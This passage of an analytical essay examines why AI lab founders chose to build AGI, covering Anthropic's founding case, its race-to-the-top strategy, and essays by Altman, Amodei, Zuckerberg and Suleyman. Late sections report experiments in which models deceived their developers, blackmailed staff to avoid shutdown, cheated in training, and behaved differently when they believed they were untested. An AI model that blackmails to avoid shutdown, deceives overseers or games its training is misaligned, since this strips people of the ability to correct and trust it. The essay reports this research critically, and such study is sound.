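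The genealogy is much weaker as an account of why people wanted AGI. The ambition is as old as the field. In his thesis, Legg quotes Herbert Simon, one of AI's pioneers, who predicted in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. The mathematics in the thesis goes back to Ray Solomonoff's work on prediction in the 1960s. Hassabis's stated motive is scientific discovery, and in 2024 he shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for DeepMind's program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Founders' statements about their own motives deserve some suspicion, and transhumanists also want to cure disease, but so do many people who have never thought about uploading their minds.

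OpenAI's emails are more about rivalry than science or utopia. They mostly discuss Google, DeepMind, salaries, computing power and who will be in charge. Musk says he founded OpenAI because Page looked forward to digital successors and he did not, which suggests that he was opposing transhumanism. But he also told the jury that Neuralink, his brain-chip company, aims at "AI-human symbiosis", so he is not clearly an opponent of transhumanism.

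For these founders, the link to eugenics is the weakest part of the account. Huxley's career shows where the word "transhumanism" and some of its hopes came from, but it does not show that Legg or Altman shared his views, and the five premises would be no less true if they did. The account is better at explaining how the argument spread and who was willing to fund AGI research when most of the field thought it was crazy.

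Gebru and Torres also make an objection that does not depend on where the ideas came from. Engineers can test a system built for a defined task, as DeepMind could check its protein predictions against shapes that laboratories had already measured. It is much less clear what would count as a test of a system that is supposed to do everything. The premise that care lowers the risk depends on careful builders being able to tell whether they had succeeded.

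## Why did Anthropic and later labs decide to build what they feared?

Anthropic's founders based much of their case on the need to have something to test in order to find out whether safety work succeeds. They argued that nobody could learn to make very powerful AI safe without working on models close to the most powerful ones, so a company devoted to safety had to train such models itself. Anthropic also claims that a careful lab at the front of the field is better than a careless one, and that good practice spreads from one lab to its rivals. People often conflate these three claims, but any one of them could be false while the others are true.

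### The split from OpenAI

Dario Amodei was OpenAI's vice president of research before he co-founded Anthropic. He had read drafts of Altman's 2015 posts, and in 2016 he co-wrote a paper on practical safety problems. Around 2019 he and his colleagues worked out scaling laws, which describe how models improve predictably as developers add data and computing power. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he recalled measuring these trends when a model cost $1,000 or $10,000 to train, and predicting that they would hold when one cost billions.

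In an interview, Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023), Amodei gave two beliefs as his reason for leaving. He believed that models would keep improving, almost without end, as developers added computing power, and that scale alone would not give a model good values, so somebody had to work on alignment as well. He told the Council that OpenAI's leaders had generally accepted the point about scale, but that he and his colleagues didn't feel those leaders took the need for care seriously.

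In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, Amodei explained his departure from OpenAI by calling it "incredibly unproductive" to argue with someone else's vision. He thought it better to leave with people you trust and carry out your own. If the new company did well, he expected others to copy it, which would change their behaviour far more than arguing with them from inside. He denied leaving because of OpenAI's deal with Microsoft or because he disliked selling AI, and pointed out that he had helped to commercialize GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

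The Decoder, a technology news site, summarizes a messier history in which Amodei was at odds with Greg Brockman from 2016, lost trust in some of OpenAI's leaders over the next two years, fought over control of the language-model projects, and felt that managers were sidelining him. Both accounts could easily be true, since people who fall out over power often disagree about principles too. The case for Anthropic doesn't depend on whether power or principle mattered more, but the reported quarrel is a reason not to treat the founders' motives as proof that their lab would be more careful.

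Amodei had said on the podcast that it doesn't matter who wins as long as everyone copies everyone else's good practices. In June 2026, Business Today (2026) reported his latest remarks about the split, in which he said, "We'll see who wins in the market". He was commenting in passing on an old quarrel, but sales are a poor measure of whether a safety strategy is working.

Anthropic (2021) announced on 28 May 2021 that it had raised $124 million to develop large AI systems that were "steerable, interpretable, and robust". AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021) named Jaan Tallinn as the lead investor and Dustin Moskovitz as another. Both were among the people most worried about AI. Tallinn had already backed DeepMind, and Altman had once proposed Moskovitz as a governor of OpenAI.

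### Why study the largest models?

The fullest statement of the founding case is Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023). Anthropic expected the computing power used to train the largest models to grow about a thousandfold in five years, and thought the chance of broadly human-level AI within a decade was above 10 per cent. Nobody knew how to train very powerful systems to behave well reliably. People would struggle to check a system more capable than themselves, as a chess novice struggles to spot a grandmaster's bad moves.

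Anthropic accepted that one could imagine a world in which small models were enough for safety research. It gave four reasons for thinking that this is not our world:

- The most serious dangers might appear only in systems near human level.
- Some safety methods work only on large models. One is constitutional AI, in which a model criticizes its own answers against a written set of principles and learns from the criticism.
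- Researchers worry mainly about future models, so they need to see how safety changes as models grow.
- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence of that will probably have to come from large models.

Anthropic's argument that safety research needs frontier models is close to Legg's "chicken and egg" argument of 2011, with the advantage that by 2023 there were models to study. It makes a good case for some safety researchers to work on frontier models, but a weaker one for them to found a company that trains and sells them. Anthropic argued that paying to use someone else's model isn't enough, because much of the research requires access to a model's internals and control over its training. But Amodei had both at OpenAI, though he didn't control the company. Anthropic's answer, that an organization must also know how to build the latest safety findings into real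 systems quickly, is really an argument for having a careful lab at the frontier.

Anthropic admitted a "difficult trade-off". Safety research on the largest models could speed up the release of dangerous ones, but too much caution would leave the most safety-minded researchers working on outdated systems. The company said it generally did not publish research that made models more capable. It had trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research instead of releasing it. Amodei told the Council that the company delayed the release by roughly six months, partly because it wasn't sure it wanted to "kick off a race", and that the delay had real commercial consequences. Despite the delay, the race began when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

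Anthropic started deploying Claude once the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed. Waiting like this is sensible for a company that wants to study the frontier without advancing it, but much harder for a company that wants to lead.

Anthropic also sorted scenarios by how hard alignment turns out to be. In an optimistic scenario, existing methods are largely enough, and one more careful lab makes little difference to the risk of catastrophe. In an intermediate scenario, catastrophe is a real possibility but can be prevented with enough work, and Anthropic expected its research to matter most here. In a pessimistic scenario, people cannot control a system much more capable than they are, so nobody should build one, and Anthropic's job would be to gather evidence of this and warn others. The company said it should act as though a pessimistic scenario were possible until it had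 sufficient evidence that it wasn't.

So Anthropic's founding case, unlike Altman's 2015 emails to Musk, included a condition for abandoning it. The condition is hard to apply because, as Anthropic acknowledged, a pessimistic world may look like an optimistic one until someone builds very powerful systems. A model that passes every test might be safe, or it might be deceiving its testers. Anthropic hoped to tell the difference through mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a neural network's calculations into steps that people can follow. It thought this "merely very difficult", while other approaches seemed nearly hopeless. If it worked, it would partly answer Gebru and Torres's objection about testing general systems.

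Even with clear evidence of a pessimistic scenario, Anthropic would have to tell its investors to give up the company's main product. Andy Matuschak, in *Anthropic*, a page of his public notes on the essay, found the case "awfully unpersuasive" partly because it never discussed incentives. He thought the founders, funders, employees and the company itself would face enormous pressure to go faster, and that anyone claiming they would resist it owed readers a long justification. His complaint is fair, and it applies even if everyone involved is sincere.

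### A bet on taking part

In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude (Business Today, 2026). The document sets out the values Anthropic wants its models to have, and the company uses it to train them. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic says that AI might be one of the most dangerous technologies in history and that the company is building it anyway. It denies that this is a contradiction and calls it "a calculated bet". The company argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, safety-focused labs should be at the frontier rather than "cede that ground to developers less focused on safety".

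This claim would hold even if small models were good enough for research, since it would still matter who made the most capable systems. It depends on the "if" being true, on Anthropic really being more careful than its rivals, and on the assumption behind the word "cede" that somebody else will take Anthropic's place at the frontier if it leaves. OpenAI and Google didn't leave when Anthropic arrived, so at first the world had one more frontier lab. Anthropic may have drawn researchers, customers and money away from less careful companies, which would somewhat reduce the danger from them. Otherwise it can reduce that danger only by changing what its rivals do.

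Anthropic also argues that commercial success helps its mission, because revenue pays for research on frontier models and gives the company more influence over policy and industry norms. This is reasonable up to a point, but the company could use the same argument to justify almost any profitable decision.

Anthropic uses the word "bet" again near the end, where it discusses whether Claude might have interests that matter morally. It writes that "a wiser and more coordinated civilization" would probably be developing advanced AI with more caution and less commercial pressure. It calls its own strategy a bet that taking part and trying to shape the technology is better than abstaining. It accepts full responsibility for what it does, acknowledges that many good and wise people disagree with it, and apologizes to Claude for any unnecessary harm it is causing.

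Unlike Bostrom, Anthropic is explaining what a company should do when humanity isn't acting as a whole, and it admits far more openly than OpenAI's founders did that this is second best. But the admission can too easily become an excuse, because Anthropic blames some of the likely harms on competition and lack of time, and every lab that joins the competition makes both worse.

### The race to the top

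Amodei told Fortune in 2023 that the chance of things going wrong was "maybe 10% or 20%." In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. He thinks the odds depend on how people build AI and how societies govern it, so a company can improve them. This is the old premise that care lowers the risk, which Amodei applies to everyone's models as well as one company's through what he calls the race to the top. He says the race to the top does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

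The strategy puts pressure on other companies in several ways. Anthropic publishes its safety methods, which other companies can adopt. Responsible practices attract the best researchers, who can choose where to work. When recruits accept a job because of some practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few of these conversations, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. Anthropic also publishes detailed analyses of risk, which should help the public and governments oversee the industry. Amodei compares the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand, and thinks people underestimate it because it mostly happens out of sight.

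Amodei's favourite example is interpretability. On the podcast he said that an early Anthropic team had worked on it for three or four years without a commercial use in mind, and had published the results. Other companies then started their own teams, some because the work inspired them and some because they didn't want to look less responsible. Each time, Anthropic lost an advantage and had to find a new good practice to compete on. Amodei likewise described OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour as a rival's version of constitutional AI. He also told the Council that other companies had followed within months of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires stricter safeguards as models become more dangerous.

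These accounts largely answer another of Matuschak's questions, why other labs would pay attention to Anthropic's safety work. But nearly all the evidence is Amodei's own testimony, and we can't know what rivals would have done without Anthropic. Interpretability is also a less clear-cut example than he suggests. Several of Anthropic's founders had worked on it at OpenAI, so a rival lab had already been willing to fund it.

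A company will copy a practice when it gains more in recruits and reputation than it spends. An interpretability team costs little compared with training a frontier model, and a policy document costs even less. But a company that withholds a finished model for six months can lose its place in the market, and easier recruiting is unlikely to make up for that. Cheap, visible practices are therefore likely to spread quickly, and expensive ones slowly, if at all. If the danger is as severe as Anthropic says it might be, the expensive practices probably matter most.

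A race to the top also requires rivals to agree on what counts as improvement. When Amodei was arguing for tighter export controls on chips, an Nvidia spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that "lobbying for regulatory capture against open source" would make AI less safe and was not a race to the top. Nvidia sells the chips, so it was hardly neutral. Still, a company that sees Anthropic's example as a way to hobble competitors has little reason to follow it.

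### Two races at once

In the November essay, Amodei concedes "a real tension" in the strategy. The strategy works better for the leading company, which can do more to pull the others upward, but being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He says that Anthropic has made many mistakes in handling this tension, and that it has many times given up revenue or large parts of its lead to keep to its mission. He thinks the record supports the strategy overall.

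Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the AI newsletter thezvi, replied that Anthropic is running two races, one to superintelligence and one to the top, and induces its rivals to join both. He doesn't regard this as a great deal because he thinks Anthropic's "top" is still "woefully inadequate". He also notes Amodei's remark that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in the lead, which would mean Anthropic could run it from second place.

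Whether higher safety standards are worth the lost time depends on whether safety improves gradually or only past a threshold. If every better practice removes some of the risk, raising standards across the industry could be worth losing some time. But if controlling a superintelligence takes methods far beyond any that exist now, raising everyone's standards part of the way would lose that time without making a superintelligence safe.

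Amodei is on the gradual side. He writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz calls this the "Operational Excellence Theory of Alignment" and complains that Amodei asserts it instead of arguing for it. Amodei writes as if we live in what Anthropic in 2023 called an optimistic or intermediate scenario. Anthropic said then that it would need sufficient evidence before ruling out the pessimistic scenario, and Mowshowitz is right to ask for that evidence.

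His suggestion about second place is less decisive, because a company close behind the leader still pushes the leader to hurry, and nobody has measured how much influence Anthropic would lose by dropping back. But if Anthropic wants to lead for the sake of safety, it still has to show that the extra influence justifies the extra speed, and in most of Amodei's examples from its early years, Anthropic influenced others before it led the market.

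Amodei also argues against stopping, because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first, expects great benefits, and believes people can build AI safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise, but Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how the company would find out.

Mowshowitz also wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant country and company joined. If Amodei said yes, Anthropic would be building AI only because others are. If he said no, as Mowshowitz suspects he would, Anthropic would have reasons to build it even without rivals. A no would be compatible with Anthropic's constitution, in which the company says that a wiser civilization would develop AI more cautiously, but not that it would refrain from developing it. Amodei now wants the field to slow down, but he still calls a halt "undesirable" as well as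 infeasible.

### Musk and Sutskever start again

Musk incorporated X.AI in Nevada on 9 March 2023. Later that month he signed an open letter asking labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. In July he announced the company publicly as xAI. He said he would pause the development of superintelligence if he could, but a pause didn't seem realistic, so he would try to build it well.

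Musk founded xAI before he signed the letter calling for a pause, which looks bad, and some people suspected that he wanted time to catch up. But the two acts are consistent if he wanted a pause and did not expect one. His reasoning was almost the same as Altman's in May 2015, though by 2023 there were more competitors.

Musk proposed a new safeguard. He thought developers were training their models to be politically correct, which he equated with training them to lie, and he promised an AI that would seek the truth and try to understand the universe. He argued that such an AI would be unlikely to wipe out people because they are an interesting part of the universe. This is a weak protection, since biologists find mice interesting and still kill them in experiments. Even a machine that kept some people alive might disregard their freedom or happiness. The plan also didn't address Sutskever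 and Brockman's old worry that Musk himself might end up in control.

Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, six months after he and other board members dismissed Altman, who soon returned. In June he founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross, an investor, and Daniel Levy, another former OpenAI researcher. They promised that the company would have one goal and one product, a safe superintelligence, and would sell nothing until it had built one. They said they would increase capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, and that their business model would insulate the work from short-term commercial pressure.

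This was the most direct answer any founder had given to the worry about incentives. It addressed pressure from customers better than pressure from investors, who put in $1 billion within three months and would presumably expect a return eventually. In their announcement, the founders said that superintelligence was within reach but gave no argument for building it rather than abstaining.

Building in private also has a drawback, which is that developers, as Amodei had told the Council, don't truly know what a model can do until they have deployed it to a million people. Sutskever moved towards this view. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he now placed more importance on releasing AI gradually and in advance, because people find it hard to imagine systems that don't exist yet and need to see them. He still saw advantages in staying out of the daily market competition,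 but he no longer treated going straight to superintelligence as the settled plan. A company that releases its models along the way gets evidence of what they can do, but it also faces much of the pressure that Safe Superintelligence set out to avoid.

| Lab | Feared outcome | Why the founders rejected abstaining | Safeguard promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2015 | Google or a few people control AGI | Altman thought almost certainly nobody could stop AI | Non-profit ownership, with benefits for everyone |
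| Anthropic, 2021 | Developers lose control of powerful AI, or people misuse it | AI is coming regardless, and safety research needs frontier models | Safety research, good practices for rivals to copy, and a halt if AI cannot be made safe |
| xAI, 2023 | Rivals build a powerful AI trained to lie | Musk wanted a pause but thought it unrealistic | A truth-seeking AI that finds people interesting |
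| Safe Superintelligence, 2024 | Commercial pressure pushes safety aside | The founders called superintelligence within reach and did not argue the point | A single product and insulation from short-term commercial pressure |

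## What do the lab leaders' essays of 2024 and 2025 keep, and what do they change?

By the autumn of 2024 the labs had customers and investors, and their leaders no longer had to explain why they had started them. Altman and Amodei began publishing essays about what would happen if they succeeded, for readers who had mostly never heard of Bostrom. Both kept his claims that superintelligence could do enormous good and is coming anyway, but they wrote about the danger very differently from him and from each other.

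### Amodei's compressed century

The fullest account of the good outcome is Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024. He opened by explaining why he and Anthropic had said so little about the benefits. He thought it was more useful to talk about risk, because he expected market forces to deliver many of the benefits whatever anyone did, while people could still greatly change the odds of a disaster. He worried that AI companies sound like propagandists when they praise AI, and thought it "bad for your soul" to spend too much time "talking your book", a trader's phrase for promoting what one already owns. He also disliked AI leaders who talk like prophets leading their people to salvation, and thought that talk of uploaded minds and space travel made the subject seem unreal to most readers.

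Amodei denied being a pessimist. He wrote that one of his main reasons for focusing on risks was that they are "the only thing standing between us" and a fundamentally positive future. Bostrom had called superintelligence a gamble that humanity would one day have to take, whereas Amodei sees the good future as roughly what happens if people deal with the risks.

This creates a difficulty for Anthropic that he didn't discuss. If markets will deliver most of the benefits anyway, the benefits are a weak reason for another company to start building AI. It can at most make them arrive a little sooner, so the case for Anthropic has to rest on lowering the risk.

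Amodei dislikes the term AGI, which he thinks has gathered too much hype, and writes about "powerful AI" instead. He means a system smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most relevant fields that can do whatever a person working remotely can do on a computer and carry out tasks lasting days or weeks by itself. The computers that trained it could run millions of copies, each working at ten to a hundred times human speed. He called this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and thought it could come as early as 2026, or take much longer.

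To work out how much such a country could do, and how fast, Amodei borrowed an idea from economics: adding more of one input helps only until something else runs short. An air force with no spare planes gains little from hiring more pilots. Intelligence runs into similar limits. Cells grow at their own speed, physicists lack data that only a bigger particle accelerator could supply, some systems are too chaotic to predict, people and laws change slowly, and nothing travels faster than light. He therefore rejected the idea that superior minds would transform the world within days. He also rejected the idea that these limits would leave extra intelligence with almost nothing to do, because he expected clever systems to find ways around many of them over time.

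Amodei applied this most carefully to biology, the field he was trained in. He argued that roughly one major discovery a year, usually a new tool such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, drives perhaps more than half of all progress. A small number of researchers make most of these discoveries, often several each, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many discoveries could also have come much earlier. Scientists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes in general. Since many of the discoveries don't depend on one another, a large group of geniuses could pursue them at the same time. Amodei guessed that powerful AI could make them at least ten times as fast, fitting 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten, which he called the "compressed 21st century". He was very sceptical that a century of progress could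 fit into one year, because some experiments have to follow others and each takes time.

One of his examples, mRNA vaccines, fits the argument badly. He said the discovery came late because other scientists didn't support the work. The inventors already had the idea but lacked money and colleagues who believed them. More geniuses would not obviously have helped unless they also decided what to fund.

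Amodei listed what he thought would follow if the estimate is right: the prevention or treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease, a fall of 95 per cent or more in cancer deaths, cures for most mental illness, and a human lifespan of about 150 years. After that, most people alive today might be able to live as long as they want, though he thought biology might not permit it. He was less worried about clinical trials than one might expect. He argued that they are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, and pointed out that regulators approved the COVID vaccines in nine months.

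He was less confident about poverty, where corruption and weak institutions get in the way, but hoped that about half of the health benefits would reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years. He saw no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy or peace, so he proposed an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies gets ahead in powerful AI, keeps advanced chips from its adversaries, and offers other countries a share of the benefits for joining its side.

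### Where Altman put the danger

A few weeks before Amodei's essay, Altman (2024) wrote in *The Intelligence Age* that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. Three thousand days from then would be the end of 2032, though The Decoder noted that he allowed it could take longer. He published *Three Observations* in February 2025, at the time of the Paris AI summit, and *The Gentle Singularity* that June.

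| Altman's essay | What he promised | By when | Dangers he mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | AI assistants, tutoring and help with healthcare, and eventually "the discovery of all physics" | The next couple of decades | Disrupted jobs, and scarce AI that people fight over and the rich monopolize |
| February 2025 | AI co-workers in every field of knowledge work, and perhaps cures for all diseases | By 2035 anyone can call on as much intellectual capacity as everyone had in 2025 | Surveillance by authoritarian governments, and workers losing power to owners |
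| June 2025 | Systems with novel insights, then robots that do real tasks, then abundant intelligence and energy | 2026, 2027 and the 2030s | Misaligned AI, concentrated control, and whole classes of jobs disappearing |

Ten years earlier, Altman had written that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He does not mention extinction in any of these three essays.

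In his 2024 essay, Sam Altman warned that wars could break out over AI if it remained a limited resource, and concluded that computing power had to become cheaper, according to heise online's *OpenAI boss predicts "age of intelligence"*. It's reasonable to worry about who gets access, but that worry is a reason to build more AI quickly, whereas the older fear that a machine will escape control is a reason to be careful about building it.

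Altman's three observations in the February essay form an argument about investment. He held that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources that go into it, so each equal gain in intelligence requires multiplying those resources by the same factor. He also held that the price of a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year. His example was the price of processing a fixed amount of text, which fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. Finally, he claimed that the value of each equal gain in intelligence rises faster than exponentially.

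The conclusion that there is "no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop" soon depends on the third observation. If the cost of progress grows exponentially, spending more is worthwhile only when the value grows faster. Altman cited scaling laws for the first observation and prices for the second, but offered nothing to support the third.

He discussed safety in part of one long sentence, where he said he expected some decisions about it to be unpopular. He also wrote that safety and individual empowerment would have to be traded off, and that OpenAI leaned towards empowerment as AGI came closer. He saw authoritarian governments using AI to control their populations as the other likely path.

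The June essay has more about danger. Altman noted that a small misalignment in a system used by hundreds of millions of people could do a great deal of harm. Near the end he proposed solving the alignment problem and then making superintelligence cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in any person, company or country. That order is sensible, but he also wrote that "the takeoff has started", meaning that AI was already speeding up AI research, and he didn't explain what OpenAI would do if capabilities advanced faster than work on alignment. In 2015 he had wanted governments to impose checkpoints, but now he wrote that society had to decide on "broad bounds".

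In "The Gentle Singularity" (2025), Sam Altman's example of misaligned AI is the social media feed, which keeps people scrolling against their own long-term wishes. It's a good example of a system pursuing a badly chosen goal, and much easier to recognize than Bostrom's paperclip factory. But people can delete the app or regulate the company, while Bostrom feared a system that nobody could correct.

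Critics noticed the reassuring tone. Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, objected that Altman was trying to convince readers that everything would be fine when the default was "very clearly" otherwise. Kahn (2025), Fortune's AI editor, cited a recent experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that improves itself by rewriting its own code. Its makers caught it attempting a kind of deception, which was easy to detect in this case, but they wrote that preventing such cheating would take more work. Kahn agreed that the takeoff might have begun but doubted that anyone yet knew it would be gentle.

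### Two contrasts

In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, published a short letter called *Personal Superintelligence*. He wrote that superintelligence was in sight and that Meta wanted to give everyone a personal version to help them pursue their own goals, probably through devices such as smart glasses. He briefly acknowledged "novel safety concerns" and said Meta would have to be careful about which models it released openly. He wrote at greater length about the danger of other companies' plans to direct superintelligence centrally, automate all valuable work and leave people living on handouts from its output.

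Zuckerberg's letter keeps the vast benefit but almost drops the possible catastrophe, leaving a disagreement with rivals about what the product is for. This also removes most of the reason for care. Someone who knew the subject only from the letter would not understand why anyone had compared AI to nuclear war.

Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder who now runs Microsoft's AI division, took the danger more seriously. In November 2025 he called for a "humanist superintelligence", meaning very advanced AI that always serves people, usually works on particular problems such as medical diagnosis or clean energy, and stays within limits. He rejected unbounded, highly autonomous systems because he thought nobody had a reassuring answer to how people would contain something designed to keep getting smarter than them.

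Suleyman's proposal is a more serious challenge to the promise-and-peril argument than Zuckerberg's. In that argument, the benefit and the danger are inseparable because both come from a mind that can do nearly everything better than people can. If narrower systems could provide most of the benefit, there would be much less reason to accept the danger. DeepMind's AlphaFold is evidence for Suleyman's view, since it works only on proteins and its developers won a Nobel Prize for it.

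Amodei's account of biology is the best evidence against Suleyman's plan to build a bounded superintelligence. Amodei argued that the large gains come only when AI does nearly everything biologists do, including choosing experiments, inventing methods and directing people and robots. A system like that is hard to keep inside one field. Suleyman's plan also doesn't stop anyone else from building an unbounded superintelligence, and a medical system that was useless at everything else wouldn't be a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition.

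### Amodei restores the other half

On 26 January 2026 Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of about 20,000 words on what could go wrong with AI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described it as a sequel to *Machines of Loving Grace*, written to jar others and provoke a public debate. Amodei had been voicing most of these fears for years, and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, considered the essay a must-read more for its remedies than for its warnings.

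Amodei asks the reader to imagine that a country of 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel prizewinner, appears somewhere in the world around 2027. He lists five things a national security adviser should worry about. The country might have hostile goals of its own. It might do whatever it is told, and so help terrorists. A dictator or a company might use it to seize power. It might compete peacefully and still put most people out of work. Or it might change life so quickly that something else goes badly wrong. In one of his examples of this last worry, an AI watches a person's every move and tells them what to do, so that their life goes well but they have no freedom or pride in what they achieve. This closely resembles Bostrom's "false utopia".

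Amodei changes the explanation of why a machine might turn on people. The older explanation, which he traces back at least 20 years, is that almost any goal is easier to reach with more power, so a capable AI will seek power and eventually push humanity aside. He thinks this mistakes a vague argument about incentives for proof. In his experience, models absorb a wide range of humanlike characters from the text they learn from, rather than pursuing one narrow goal, and later training selects among those characters. He still thinks a model could go wrong by picking up a paranoid or violent character, drawing an extreme moral conclusion, or modeling itself on the rebellious machines in science fiction.

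He supports this with Anthropic's own experiments. When researchers gave Claude training data suggesting that Anthropic was evil, it deceived and undermined Anthropic's employees. When they told it that it was about to be shut down, it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the switch, and models from other companies often did the same. In a third experiment, researchers told Claude not to cheat in training environments where cheating was possible. It cheated anyway, apparently concluded that it was a "bad person", and began behaving destructively in other ways. The researchers fixed this by telling it to cheat whenever it could and explaining that this would help them understand the environments.

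The last case involved real training environments, so it answers the complaint that such experiments merely trap the model. It's encouraging that the problem had a simple fix, but less encouraging that few people would have guessed it.

If models don't have a single overriding goal, there is less reason to expect that they will inevitably seek power. But Bostrom's 2003 argument that a friendly superintelligence would stay friendly also depended on a single goal, so without one, a model's good behavior is weaker evidence of how it will behave in new circumstances. Amodei accepts this point in practice. He reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes recognized that researchers were testing it, and that another model behaved worse when researchers altered its internal workings to make it believe it wasn't being tested.

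Amodei argues that people are protected from biological terrorism partly because few have both the ability and the desire to make a biological weapon. AI might remove that protection by guiding an ordinary person through the work. Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that models might already be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. The company added a filter that blocks dangerous answers, which accounts for close to 5 per cent of the cost of running some models.

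Amodei also writes much more about money than he did in 2024. He repeats his prediction that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. He imagines AI companies and their suppliers earning about $3 trillion a year, and individuals with fortunes well into the trillions. John D. Rockefeller's peak wealth was about 2 per cent of the American economy, and Elon Musk's had already passed that share. Amodei suggests progressive taxes, perhaps aimed at AI companies, and says that Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth.

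Amodei also sees the money as a reason why danger doesn't lead to restraint. He calls AI "such a glittering prize" that civilization finds it very hard to impose any limits on it. He considers export controls on chips and modest regulation common sense, yet American policymakers had largely rejected them. He calls this "the trap". He does not say how far it affects Anthropic, which competes for the same prize. He does list AI companies as the fourth most worrying group that might seize power, after the Chinese Communist Party, democracies that are competitive in AI, and other undemocratic countries with large datacentres. He admits that this is awkward to say as the head of an AI company.

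### Bostrom's argument and theirs

The essays focus on benefits to people alive now. Bostrom's other 2003 argument, about astronomical waste, gave safety overwhelming priority over speed for the sake of trillions of possible future people. Amodei instead hopes his friends' children will grow up thinking of disease as we think of scurvy, and Altman pictures people with more time to enjoy with their families. On a person-affecting view, which Bostrom had treated as the serious exception to his rule, these are the people who matter morally. About sixty million people die each year, so if powerful AI would save many of them, each year of delay would leave many deaths unprevented. The choice between speed and safety then depends on how those deaths compare with the lives that moving faster would put at risk.

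Neither Altman nor Amodei says in these essays how much future people matter. Amodei left out space and uploaded minds in 2024 partly because they put readers off, so the omission doesn't show that he gives the distant future no weight. In 2026 he imagined thousands of worlds facing the same test, some surviving and others destroying themselves, which suggests he cares about more than the present generation. If he does, readers take a stronger case for speed from *Machines of Loving Grace* than he would make himself.

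The time scale has shrunk even more. Bostrom's claim that humanity will get every important technology eventually was compatible with a wait of a hundred thousand years. Altman counts in thousands of days, and Amodei in the five to ten years after powerful AI arrives, so their essays give a founder a near date, which Bostrom's claim could not. The essays support it with the record of scaling, which Amodei described in 2026 as a smooth, decade-long rise in what models can do. This record is much better evidence about timing than Bostrom had, but evidence that AI is improving quickly doesn't show that nobody could slow it down.

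A short time scale also makes a pause look worse. Someone who expects most diseases to disappear within ten years will see a ten-year delay as doubling the wait, while someone thinking about galaxies will see it as negligible. But a short time scale leaves less time to learn how to control the technology, and in *Superintelligence* Bostrom considered this a good reason to prefer a later arrival. Altman writes far more about the harm of delay than about the need for time to learn control.

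Bostrom's 2003 paper puts the responsibility for being careful on the designers of the superintelligence, who would choose its goals, and addresses its advice about timing to humanity as a whole. Altman uses "we" for the whole AI industry, which he says is building "a brain for the world". Although this sounds like Bostrom's "we", it refers to competing firms, which can't be careful together unless somebody makes them agree. Altman doesn't discuss how that would happen.

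Amodei doesn't think one careful company is enough. In 2024 he thought it dangerous to see companies as shaping the world by themselves, and in 2026 he wrote that the worst companies can endanger everyone even if the best ones have excellent practices. He believed the only solution was legislation. In Yudkowsky's terms, the plan has changed from a local one to a majoritarian one, which needs most people to go along. If Amodei is right, Anthropic's models can't secure a good outcome alone, and its case depends on what it can learn and whom it can persuade.

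The lab leaders now often fear what a government might do with AI. In 2003 Bostrom mainly feared a machine with the wrong goals, though he also worried about creators who served only a few people. Amodei calls AI-powered authoritarianism "too terrible to contemplate" and puts the Chinese Communist Party first among those who might use AI to seize power. Altman raises a similar fear in February 2025. In response, Altman wants individuals to have more control over AI, including through more openly released models, while Amodei wants democracies to keep the best chips to themselves.

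This change affects the argument's logic more than any of the others. A misaligned machine is dangerous whoever builds it, so fear of one gives everybody a reason to slow down, while fear of a rival state gives one's own side a reason to hurry. Bostrom's "with great care, as soon as possible" already contained some of this conflict, but his reason for haste was nanotechnology, and a rival government, unlike nanotechnology, might speed up in response. Amodei recognizes that taking time to build safe systems is "in genuine tension" with staying ahead of authoritarian countries. His two fears also conflict in what they assume, since his worst political scenario requires somebody to have solved much of the alignment problem, because a dictator needs an obedient AI, while his worst technical scenario assumes that nobody has.

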